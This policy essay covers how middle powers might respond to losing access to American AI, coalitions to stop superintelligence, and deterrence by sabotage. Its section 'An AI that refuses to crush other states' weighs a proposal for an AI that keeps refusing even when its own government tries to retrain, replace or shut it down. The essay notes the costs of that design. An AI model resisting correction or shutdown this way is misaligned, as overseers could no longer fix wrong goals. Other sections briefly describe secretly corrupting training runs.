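Allies would rarely want to suspend the whole treaty. They would more often want to stop sharing certain data or limit the use of a base, which are covered by separate agreements with their own notice periods. Germany, for example, must give two years' notice to end the treaty that allows American forces on its soil. Allies could shorten such periods when they next renew the agreements. A new AI coalition could adopt the two-thirds rule from the start and review each suspension every year.

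### Retaliating for someone else's injury

A country may refuse a new data centre permit or end voluntary cooperation without any special legal justification, as long as it has not promised otherwise. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion. A countermeasure, by contrast, would normally break an obligation, such as a limit on tariffs, and is lawful only in response to another state's illegal act. It must be proportionate, aim to end the violation or obtain reparation, and usually follow a warning. It may never involve force, so it cannot justify an attack on an AI project, and the claim that states could attack such projects in self-defence is a separate one.

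The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow an injured state to take countermeasures but leave open whether other states may take them on its behalf. Supporters of a right to help can point out that governments Russia had not attacked froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. Opponents fear that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers and punish rivals before any court had established the facts. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that states may take countermeasures together against cyberattacks, and France rejected that view the same year.

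The EU's anti-coercion regulation acknowledges that member states may not be entitled to act against coercion of the Union, and gives this as one reason for creating an instrument at EU level. A group such as the EU, Canada and Japan would have no common institution to act for it.

Allies would also have to show that the original pressure was illegal. The EU regulation treats sufficiently serious coercion as a wrongful act. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary ban on intervention. An AI cut-off would be even harder to challenge, since no general rule obliges a state to let its companies sell AI abroad.

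Middle powers could reduce both problems by jointly negotiating a single access agreement with the United States. Cutting off any member would then break a promise to all of them, and the agreement could allow each to respond. The United States would probably prefer separate agreements for the same reason. If it refused a joint one, the middle powers could still prepare a common list of retorsions, which are lawful however the dispute over countermeasures is settled.

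### Automatic first steps

The International Energy Agency has had automatic triggers for emergency action since oil importers founded it in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Members must hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. If supplies fall by 7%, they must also cut demand and share oil, unless a special majority votes not to. Members have never activated the sharing system. They have preferred to release reserves by agreement, as in 1991 and 2022, and the treaty had already required them to build these reserves.

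An AI agreement could use a technical trigger. Members might run the same test requests every hour from government accounts in five countries. If requests from three of the accounts failed for 24 hours because of a foreign government's order, members would automatically open reserve servers, release fallback models and call ministers together. These steps harm nobody, so a false alarm would do little damage. Retaliation would still need a vote, in line with the Observatory's principle that political control should increase as the consequences of a response become more serious.

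Choosing the threshold is difficult because a supplier's government could stay just below it by delaying new models or limiting how much each customer can use. The EU's temporary cap on gas prices would have taken effect only if prices stayed above €180 per megawatt-hour for three working days, and it expired in 2025 without being triggered. Test accounts also cannot detect an authoritarian turn, so members would have to name in advance the political events that count as one.

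European leaders have so far proposed automatic meetings. In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an Emergency Security Protocol that would let one member state summon all 27 governments after sabotage or a cyberattack (Martin, *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*, 2026). A draft of her speech also included a forum with Britain, Norway, Canada and Ukraine (Euractiv, *Von der Leyen will in ihrer Rede zur Lage der Union*, 2026). The Commission promises to work with like-minded partners on testing AI models and on early warning (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). That work could supply the measurements that a trigger needs.

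Someone must have the authority to act in an emergency. Under the EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, the Council declares an emergency, and the Commission can then ask companies to prioritize orders for essential goods. The EU Chips Act has a similar procedure for semiconductors. An AI law could let a named official activate fallback models immediately, with confirmation by the legislature within a week. Governments may resist such a law because whoever holds this power would be blamed for using it too early.

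### Emergency rules for computing and electricity

During a cut-off, hospitals, tax offices and banks would compete for the same domestic servers. A law could rank their uses beforehand and require data centre operators to serve the most urgent first. It should also protect those servers' electricity supply, since grid operators disconnect some customers when power runs short and may not know which buildings run essential AI.

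Some European laws allow more drastic steps. In September 2022 Germany put the local subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, under government trusteeship. Rosneft remained the owner, but officials controlled the refineries and kept them running. Taking over an American data centre would be less useful, because the operator could lock the software or refuse to maintain it.

Restricting a foreign-owned company can provoke retaliation, as the Netherlands found in 2025. In September it used a 1952 law for the first time to restrict decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory within days, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

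Such powers also make a country less attractive to investors. An owner who saw a 1% chance each year of losing a $10 billion data centre without compensation would want about $100 million more in annual profit. Governments could reduce that extra amount by writing compensation into the law and limiting the powers to temporary control of a small part of the capacity.

### Model weights and state data abroad

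A contract could require an AI company to keep a copy of its model's weights in an allied country. Software buyers already use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which an independent company holds a program's source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Microsoft promised in 2025 to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary.

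An AI developer could store its model's encrypted weights in a secure data centre and split the key among itself, the host government and an independent trustee. Any two of them together could unlock the model. If the developer stopped its service for a reason the contract did not allow, the host government and the trustee could keep the model running.

Storing the weights abroad would give the host country little control if only the developer held the key. Similarly, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries, but those countries cannot use them without American codes. The US government would also have to let the weights leave the country, and it could forbid the developer to hand over part of the key. Developers would worry that spies might steal the weights, their most valuable product, from a foreign site.

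The stored copy would also become outdated. If open-weight models stayed about three months behind the best closed ones, they would match the stored copy about three months after a cut-off. The contract would therefore provide a few months of better AI, which could be valuable for repairing software but might not justify a large concession. The contract would be worth much more if open releases stopped.

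State data is easier to protect because a government already owns it. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg data centre. The agreement bars Luxembourg's officials from entering Estonia's part of the centre without permission. This "data embassy" would allow Estonia to keep governing if an invader seized its territory.

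Ukraine changed its law to allow state data to be stored abroad only about a week before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, then moved much of the data to American cloud companies. This protected the data from Russia, but the same arrangement would not protect an ally's data from the United States. Countries can also lose records without being attacked. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed a storage system that was available to some 750,000 officials and had no outside backup.

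A data embassy could also hold the servers and fallback models that a government needs to process its records. The main risk is that the host country's politics might change too. Using two hosts would reduce this risk, but each additional copy adds expense and gives spies another target.

### Visas and rehearsals

Researchers might want to leave a great power that had turned authoritarian, and a country that had already prepared visas could hire them before others did. In July 2023, Canada offered 10,000 work permits to skilled workers on temporary American visas and received enough applications to fill them within two days. The EU's law on temporary protection for refugees is a useful model for this kind of preparation. Member states adopted it in 2001 and first activated it eight days after the invasion of Ukraine began in 2022.

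Security checks would take longer than issuing a visa, because a foreign government could plant spies among the applicants. The United States might also treat a researcher's unpublished knowledge as a controlled export. Governments could screen volunteers in advance, but a leaked list of people willing to leave would endanger them.

Joint exercises would test whether the laws and agreements work in practice. The EU's cybersecurity agency has run Cyber Europe, a large simulated attack, about every two years since 2010. In an AI version, three governments could lose access to a model at 11 pm, and the organizers would check whether anyone had the authority to open the reserve servers. Governments tend to avoid exercises that might embarrass them, so they could agree to share the detailed results only with each other.

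### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Laws written to protect a country from a foreign autocrat could also help an autocrat at home. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament responded to the pandemic by letting the government rule by decree without a time limit. The government gave up that power in June but later declared other emergencies, and it was still issuing emergency decrees in 2025. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in 2021 that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Wars and economic crises may explain part of this link, because they cause both emergencies and democratic decline.

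Control of computing would be especially dangerous. A prime minister who could take over the country's data centres and shut out other users would have exclusive access to AI, which Davidson and colleagues warn could make a coup possible. The law should therefore give the emergency servers to an independent operator, keep them open to parliament and the courts, and forbid their use for new surveillance.

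Time limits on emergency powers help if renewing the powers becomes harder over time. Under South Africa's constitution, a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, but every later extension needs 60%, so a government with 55% of the seats would need votes from other parties. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does.

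However, British ministers did not use that act during the pandemic. They relied mainly on a public health law with weaker parliamentary checks. A careful new law for AI emergencies would offer little protection if ministers could get the same control over data centres through an older one, so parliaments should review their existing emergency laws before adding another.

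## A coalition to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it

Emergency laws could help a country cope with losing access to advanced AI, but they would not stop a great power from building superintelligence. A proposal from late 2025 describes an international agreement to prevent anyone from building it. Middle powers would start the agreement without the United States or China, then press both to join. The proposal is a companion to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which warned middle powers against relying on a patron.

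### The middle-power agreement

The proposal takes its technical rules from other proposals, such as a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored data centre.

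Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a secret project would have to link many small clusters. States would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods would let developers build more capable AI without exceeding the limit.

The middle-power agreement adds a way to push reluctant states into accepting such rules. The pressure would rise in steps:

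1. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. If a non-member pursues dangerous AI research, members tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. If the research continues, they impose a broad embargo and finally isolate the country's economy completely.
4. In extreme cases, they treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

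Members would agree beforehand which research crosses a red line and what penalty follows, and they would all impose it. A great power would then know what to expect, and its retaliation would fall on the whole group instead of one country.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to take part without provoking a great power or giving up much. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. Eventually the United States or China might join as the best way to hold back the other.

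The import restrictions would hurt members from the start. Members could lose access to the best American models, as they did in June 2026, but this time by choice and perhaps for years. They could keep running open-weight models they had already downloaded, but their developers could not train a replacement above the limit.

### Who could reach 20%

The main democratic middle powers easily meet the economic half of the threshold but not the population half. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 29% of world output, but their 760 million people make up only 9% of the world's 8.3 billion. To meet the population requirement, they would need to be joined by countries with another 900 million people.

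| Members | World GDP | World population | Could the agreement start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core group above | 29% | 9% | No |
| Core group and India | 33% | 27% | Yes |
| Core group, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 33% | 21% | Yes |
| Core group, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, South Africa, Colombia and Argentina | 36% | 20% | Barely |
| Core group and China | 46% | 26% | Yes, with a great power as a founder |

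India is the simplest addition, but V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy and Freedom House rates it partly free. A democracy test strict enough to exclude the United States would exclude India too. The longest list in the table leaves out India but would fall below 20% if even Argentina left. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, such as cheap chips or a veto over sanctions.

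A coalition against superintelligence therefore cannot be limited to democracies. It doesn't need to be, because members have to let inspectors count their chips but don't have to share intelligence or model weights. Governments could admit only democracies to the smaller group that shares models and backup servers, and open the prevention agreement to any state that accepts inspections.

The threshold is also a poor measure of the power to slow AI development. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have less than 3% of the world's people but control most of the chokepoints in chipmaking. The agreement could start sooner if it took effect once they joined. The larger group would have more legitimacy, however, and more members to share the burden of retaliation.

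### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead from the beginning. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council. Either could veto a decision, and together they would appoint the head of the technical staff and set the budget. Other states could join some debates if invited. A training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a European laboratory would need both approvals for a run of that size on the JUPITER supercomputer.

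Middle powers would mostly accept inspections and enforce controls on chips. They could also ask for seats on the council, which may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands and South Korea. MIRI also names the Netherlands and Taiwan as key participants. China would probably object to Taiwan signing as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

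This treaty would give allies little protection against an authoritarian turn. If American democracy failed, two authoritarian governments would control inspections of everyone else's computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous, because it could leave a superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its builders could control it. But a government could misuse lists of researchers and chips immediately, even if superintelligence never came.

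In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) also asks the United States to lead, by banning superintelligence at home and then seeking an international agreement. Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group, and reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits, up to a ban. They make up less than a tenth of the two parliaments, and supporting a ban is much easier than supporting an embargo against the United States.

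### Deterrence by sabotage

The great powers might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that each would, if necessary, sabotage the other's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape control, and that this threat would deter both from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

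Sabotage would begin with spying. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt a training run, so that the finished model performed badly without its developers knowing why. If that failed, a state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think large data centres are too exposed to protect, since building one underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one.

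Delaney gives this kind of deterrence about a 25% chance of slowing AI by at least six months. The chance is low, even though Delaney considers each of the three required steps more likely than not, because it comes from multiplying their probabilities. Delaney puts a 70% chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60% on China then doing enough damage to cause such a delay, and 60% on the United States backing down. These figures are personal judgements.

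Deciding when to attack is difficult because AI takes over research gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and will hesitate to attack a nuclear power. They might take the risk once an intelligence explosion was clearly under way, but by then sabotage might be too late.

Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about superpowers, but smaller states can help with sabotage. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get the Stuxnet worm into Iran's nuclear plant. Middle powers could also become targets. If a country hosts an American data centre in return for access to AI, China might attack the centre to slow an American project. Hosts could reduce the danger by building such centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise.

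### Could penalties stop a state that expects to win?

A government that expects total victory can justify enormous losses. Suppose economic isolation would cost a great power 5% of its output a year for four years, or a fifth of one year's output in total. If its leaders think superintelligence would double national income for ten years, the gain would equal ten years' current output. Even a 2% chance of that gain would be enough to offset the loss.

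Penalties that slow the project are more promising. If losing Korean memory chips cut the chance of success from 50% to 30%, the expected loss would be two years' output, ten times the direct cost of isolation. The coalition should therefore choose penalties mainly for how much they delay dangerous research. Leaders who came to believe they might lose control of their own AI would also value success less.

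Past sanctions give little reason to expect that economic pressure alone would work. The countries that sanctioned Russia in 2022 produced more than half of world output and Russia about 2%, yet Russia kept fighting. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that seek forbidden weapons, but North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions. In both cases the strongest states were also pressing much weaker ones, whereas a coalition of middle powers would have to press a stronger state.

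An embargo on both great powers would also slow the United States more than China and could help China take the lead. American companies depend on EUV machines and advanced memory, while China already does without the machines and faces American limits on buying the memory. Washington would have good reason to object, and so would many citizens of the coalition's own countries. Members could reduce the risk of China taking the lead by asking it to accept inspections before they restrict supplies to American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so Beijing might at least consider inspections.

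Critics raised a similar objection when the middle-power proposal appeared. They argued that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept huge economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. A co-author agreed and said the proposal included a right to self-defence for this reason. In the worst case, sanctions might slow the great powers while middle powers prepared a military threat, and the co-author thought that threat had a good chance of working. This reply makes the plan depend on force when superintelligence seems close, which is when the plan matters most.

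The critics also expected Washington to draw members away with private threats and offers, a problem for any middle-power alliance. The same author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but acknowledged that the first version had not dealt with the problem. The author trusted conviction more, arguing that a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even a safe American superintelligence would end its country's independence. Few governments have shown that they believe this. In June 2026 America's allies mostly asked for access to its best models, not for a halt to building them.

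MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) goes further than the critics and argues that some people racing to build superintelligence cannot be deterred, so states must make it impossible to build. It compares the effort to the alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. That alliance shows that enemies can cooperate, but its members were fighting an attacker already at war with them. The states that would have to cooperate on AI are also the ones creating the danger.

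### Is AI research an armed attack?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". An earlier version of MIRI's treaty relied on Article 51, and its *Article XII* argued that the speed and scale of the danger might require pre-emptive action against superintelligence projects. MIRI's *Summary* of the later draft describes narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities of such projects as a last resort.

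Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the burning of an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Training an AI model would rarely meet this test, because the developer may not intend to harm anyone and nobody can say when or whether harm would follow.

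The best legal argument for acting early is that a state might have no later chance to defend itself. Britain's attorney general accepted in 2017 that whether a state will have another chance is relevant to whether an attack is imminent. If a superintelligence could disable every other country's defences, a state that waited to be attacked could never respond. But the attorney general was discussing armed groups and others who intend to attack, not researchers whose product might become dangerous.

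States have used similar reasoning to justify attacks on nuclear programmes, with limited acceptance. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. Israel and the United States also claimed self-defence when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Many international lawyers rejected the claim, but the Council did not condemn the strikes.

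The self-defence claim is therefore weak under current law. Members cannot strengthen it much by writing it into their own agreement, because a treaty does not remove the rights of countries that have not signed it, and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Such a clause might gradually change how states interpret self-defence, but it would also give other states an excuse for their own attacks. If a European coalition could bomb an American data centre for training a dangerous model, Russia could claim the same right against a European one.

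That risk conflicts with the plan for a joint frontier laboratory. Training a model with 10^26 operations would use 100 times the limit the coalition was trying to impose on everyone else. Middle powers could prepare for both projects but could not carry out both at once.

### Weapons of mass destruction as a substitute

Another reader of the proposal worried that middle powers would seek weapons of mass destruction instead of joining the coalition. Such weapons might cost far less than a national AI industry, especially if a country could steal foreign models. A government could add a "fail-deadly" system that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its leadership. With its own deterrent, it would not have to trust other members or give up any sovereignty.

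Middle powers are most likely to seek nuclear weapons where leaders fear domination by another state more than a loss of control over AI. A nuclear weapon might discourage a great power from invading a country or giving it orders, but it could not stop an AI that had escaped from a laboratory abroad. If Japan or South Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build one, the withdrawal would also weaken one of the precedents the middle-power agreement relies on.

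### The case against stopping

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. They want it to last as long as necessary, potentially decades. About 60 million people die each year, so if better AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 200 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the halt would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is already too high, while someone who thinks the chance is far below 1% would reject the halt.

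Others would prefer a democratic country to win the race. Delaney notes that people who strongly oppose giving China a large share of future power might want the United States to harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. Forethought published a plan in which allies help the United States beat China in return for good terms. That plan would also let the race continue, so it carries the risks of the Vassal's Wager.

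Pressure could also speed up the race. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some hidden. A public 20% threshold would give them years of warning. They might also move training into military sites or spread it over many locations, which would make later inspections harder. Supporters can reply that the great powers already have strong reasons to race, but an embargo on memory chips would give them another reason to hurry while their stocks lasted.

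But the coalition may not have years to grow. Barnett reports estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI by 3 to 60 times a year. At those rates, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than the 10^24 limit in about one to four years. A dangerous model would be even harder to control once someone had trained it. Each copy of the best open models takes up only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's hard drive, and no inspector could prove that a developer had deleted every copy.

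Middle powers could prepare for a halt without first deciding whether to demand one. Delaney recommends research on verification regardless of one's view of sabotage, since inspections could support a slowdown, a limit on particular uses or a complete halt. Barnett wants governments to preserve the option of a halt at a small cost today. Canada and the EU, for instance, could let each other's inspectors try to identify forbidden training runs on the JUPITER supercomputer, which both already use, and publish how often the inspectors succeeded.

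## Binding a power that is already dominant

Inspections and embargoes might fail to stop a great power from building superintelligence, and its allies would then depend on how it chose to treat them. They could ask for promises in advance, but the great power might ignore these once it no longer needed allies. In September 1944, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in a signed note that the United States and Britain would keep working together on atomic energy after the war until both agreed to stop. Roosevelt died seven months later, and in August 1946 Congress barred officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

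### The commitment problem

A government that follows only its own interests breaks a promise when it would gain more than it would lose. Patell and Guest apply this rule to a United States that expects a decisive advantage from AI. If attacking a country's independence would gain the United States $100 billion but cost it $500 billion in lost trade and trust, it would keep its promise. If superintelligence raised the gain to $10 trillion, the same loss would no longer deter it. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which new leaders may want different things, or current leaders may change their minds when dominance comes within reach.

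A leader cannot solve either problem by spending money in advance to prove its good intentions. An aggressive government would also pay to keep others calm until it was too strong to stop. The money would be gone whether or not the government later kept its promise, so the payment would not affect that choice.

A dominant power is more likely to keep a promise if other countries hold something valuable that it would lose only by breaking its word. The promise would bind completely if the power had made itself unable to break it, an arrangement Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee.

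Weaker measures can still reassure other governments while the future is uncertain. Suppose an ally would stop supplying chips if it saw more than a 10% chance of being dominated. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it against allies. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5% chance of being dominated, so the ally would stop. Measures that cut the chance of the advantage being used against allies to 30% would lower the overall risk to 7.5%, and the ally would keep supplying chips. But the ally must ask whether the measures have actually reduced the risk, because a leader planning to dominate it would also want it to feel safe and keep supplying chips.

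Patell and Guest propose these measures for an American government that wants to dissuade rivals such as China from starting a war to stop its AI programme. Most allies cannot threaten such a war, so Washington has less reason to reassure them. Allies would probably have to demand the measures in return for supplying chips, sites or diplomatic support.

### Seven measures of restraint

The table below lists the seven measures that Patell and Guest think the United States could begin soon. The last two columns apply them to an ally.

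| Measure | What an ally could check | How the leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Whether officials repeat the same assurances over several years | Change its policy |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Published specifications, and models on public sale | Retrain a private copy |
| Hardware limits | Chip designs and samples, if allied factories make them | Use older chips, or make new ones without the limits |
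| Staffing | Appointees' public records | Dismiss them |
| Internal use rules | The published rules, but not how officials apply them | Grant a secret exception |
| Special access programmes | The law and policy, but not the weapons | Restore the old secrecy rules |
| War powers | Laws and votes in Congress | Argue that the law does not cover an AI attack |

Diplomacy takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of a dominant power's intentions, but regular meetings would let allies notice a change of attitude and negotiate stronger measures. The president could also appoint military leaders who have long defended other countries' sovereignty. This would be weak evidence too, because nobody knows how they would behave with far more power than any general has ever had.

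A **model specification** is a developer's written description of how its AI should behave, which the developer uses to train the AI. The United States has already pledged in the UN Charter to respect other states' sovereignty, and developers could write the same principle into their specifications. Their models might then refuse to plan an invasion. In 2026, however, the Pentagon demanded that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" and blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits. An ally that asked for built-in refusals would be asking Washington to accept limits from a foreign government soon after rejecting them from an American company.

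**Rules on internal use** would make such refusals harder to remove. The government could record every removal, let only a few people use the altered model, and require a public process for changing the model's specification. Allies would gain more from these rules if their own officers received the records.

**Hardware limits** would prevent a system from having certain dangerous abilities at all. Patell and Guest discuss chips with built-in controls, which may take several years to develop. Since most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, an allied government could inspect them during production. But an AI that could not design weapons might still do general research that helps people design them.

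**Special access programmes** protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. The defence secretary can exempt a programme from normal reporting, so that only a few people in Congress learn about it. Patell and Guest suggest banning this exemption for weapons developed with AI and pledging to use such weapons only in response to aggression. They warn that announcing the change could alarm rivals, who might infer that such weapons were coming.

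Stronger **war powers** for Congress would make it harder for a president to attack alone. But presidents have found ways around the existing law. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the law's 60-day limit did not apply. A 2014 reform bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI could carry out a cyberattack over a weekend without any soldiers, and the bill would not have covered it. The president can also limit notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders, an exception that Patell and Guest want Congress to tighten.

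A determined president could undo all seven measures, but some more quickly and quietly than others. Repealing a war powers law would take public votes, while an official could retrain a model in secret within days. Allies should therefore value the laws partly for the warning a repeal would give them, and decide beforehand how they would respond.

### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest also suggest that the United States place valuable assets in other countries as a deposit. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state's sovereignty, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Allies that want American data centres for economic reasons could ask for this right when they negotiate to host them.

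The deposit of chips would have to be enormous. If American computing capacity doubled every year, losing a tenth of it would set the country back by about eight weeks, and losing half would set it back by a year. The United States would be very unlikely to put half its capacity abroad, and a dominant military might recapture the chips. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, which would force the United States to strike the host and its intended victim at the same time.

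### An AI that refuses to crush other states

Tom Davidson's plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, has a second stage in case they cannot keep enough economic and military strength. They would first ask for a pause in AI development. If Washington refused, they would demand that US superintelligence be unable to help crush them, whatever the US government ordered. Under this arrangement, the United States could still grow much richer than everyone else, but its AI would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson also suggests training the AI to guarantee equal access to frontier models.

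He argues that Washington might accept because it does not need to conquer its allies. In return, other countries would trade with it, leave its data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war. It is plausible that Washington would give up outright invasion, but less plausible that it would give up pressure that great powers use routinely, such as tariffs or threats to withdraw troops. The two sides would have to agree on which kinds of pressure counted as interference, and the AI would have to apply their definition to cases they had not foreseen.

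Davidson himself raises a more serious objection. To bind the United States permanently, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the government tried to retrain it, turn it off, replace it with a stronger model, pass new laws or bomb its data centres. Americans would have to give a machine lasting political and military power, which Davidson admits might seem insane to them. He expects governments would in practice hand over control gradually, without a clear moment when they could no longer take it back.

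The handover would also make mistakes permanent. Patell and Guest note that researchers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a truly binding refusal would remove part of that ability. Someone could use the same technique to lock in malicious goals. But if humans can always change the AI, the leader can remove the refusal. Middle powers would probably be wiser to accept a refusal that takes time and many people's cooperation to remove, although it would protect them less.

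Davidson recommends starting early, because allies will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. For now, allies could ask to see the specifications of models that the American government uses, and argue for military AI that obeys international law.

### Why checking a training run is not enough

Even if inspectors watched the whole training run and confirmed that the finished model refuses to attack other countries, whoever held its weights could retrain it. Patell and Guest report that retraining can remove refusals cheaply. Another model might be running in a data centre the inspectors didn't know about. The leader could also use an approved model for medical or engineering research and apply the results to a weapon that needs no AI.

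Later models would also have to inherit the refusal, since AI already helps to build its successors. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving it, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99% per generation, that chance would be about 90%. Nobody knows the real figure. In September OpenAI acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to" AI that improves itself fully and remains aligned with human intentions, according to Fortune (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

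Even an AI that always refused would not be enough if people could overpower it with other weapons or models. Davidson compares judging whether they could to predicting who would win a civil war. Inspectors would have to know what every army, company and rival AI in the country could do, and keep checking as this changed.

### Switches on the leader's data centres

Allies could try to protect an access agreement with switches that disable American data centres. In Davidson's version, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps sharing its AI. If the United States later cut them off, they could destroy the data centres. A related idea is to put the centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

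Patell and Guest discuss an automatic version that would cut power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no great power could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A switch that physically cuts power would not need other governments to cooperate, which makes it more effective and more dangerous.

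Giving more allies a switch makes a shutdown harder to block but raises the risk of an accidental one. If ten allies each held a switch, and each had a 1% chance a year of triggering it by mistake, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be almost 10% a year. If a shutdown required any three of them, and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 1 in 9,000 a year. But the United States could then block a shutdown by disabling or winning over eight allies instead of all ten. Requiring three allies to agree also wouldn't stop a hacker who had broken into several systems, or an enemy who forged evidence of an American attack.

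A shutdown could stop hospitals and banks as well as military AI, and the United States might treat it as an armed attack. In a crisis, Washington would want to disable the switches before breaking the agreement, and allies who suspected this would want to use them first. The threat might also not be believable, since an ally that carried it out would be destroying the AI it wanted back and inviting retaliation from a much stronger state.

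A less drastic switch could pause part of the computing for a day and restart it automatically. It would do less harm if triggered by mistake, and allies might dare to use it. However, it would not stop a leading power that had built other data centres without switches. Washington is very unlikely to accept either version while it has a choice.

### Shared ownership

Allies might have more influence over a superintelligence they helped to build. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. The partners would share the cost of frontier training runs, and allies would contribute chips, researchers and energy. Allies might use the model through a central service, or receive copies for licensed organisations to run at home.

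The United States would still keep control. Its government would make the main decisions, its security agencies would protect the project, and the computers would be on American soil. Allies could object, or leave and take their contributions with them. Belfield judges this design better than purely private and purely national projects on five of seven qualities, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but ranks it last on feasibility.

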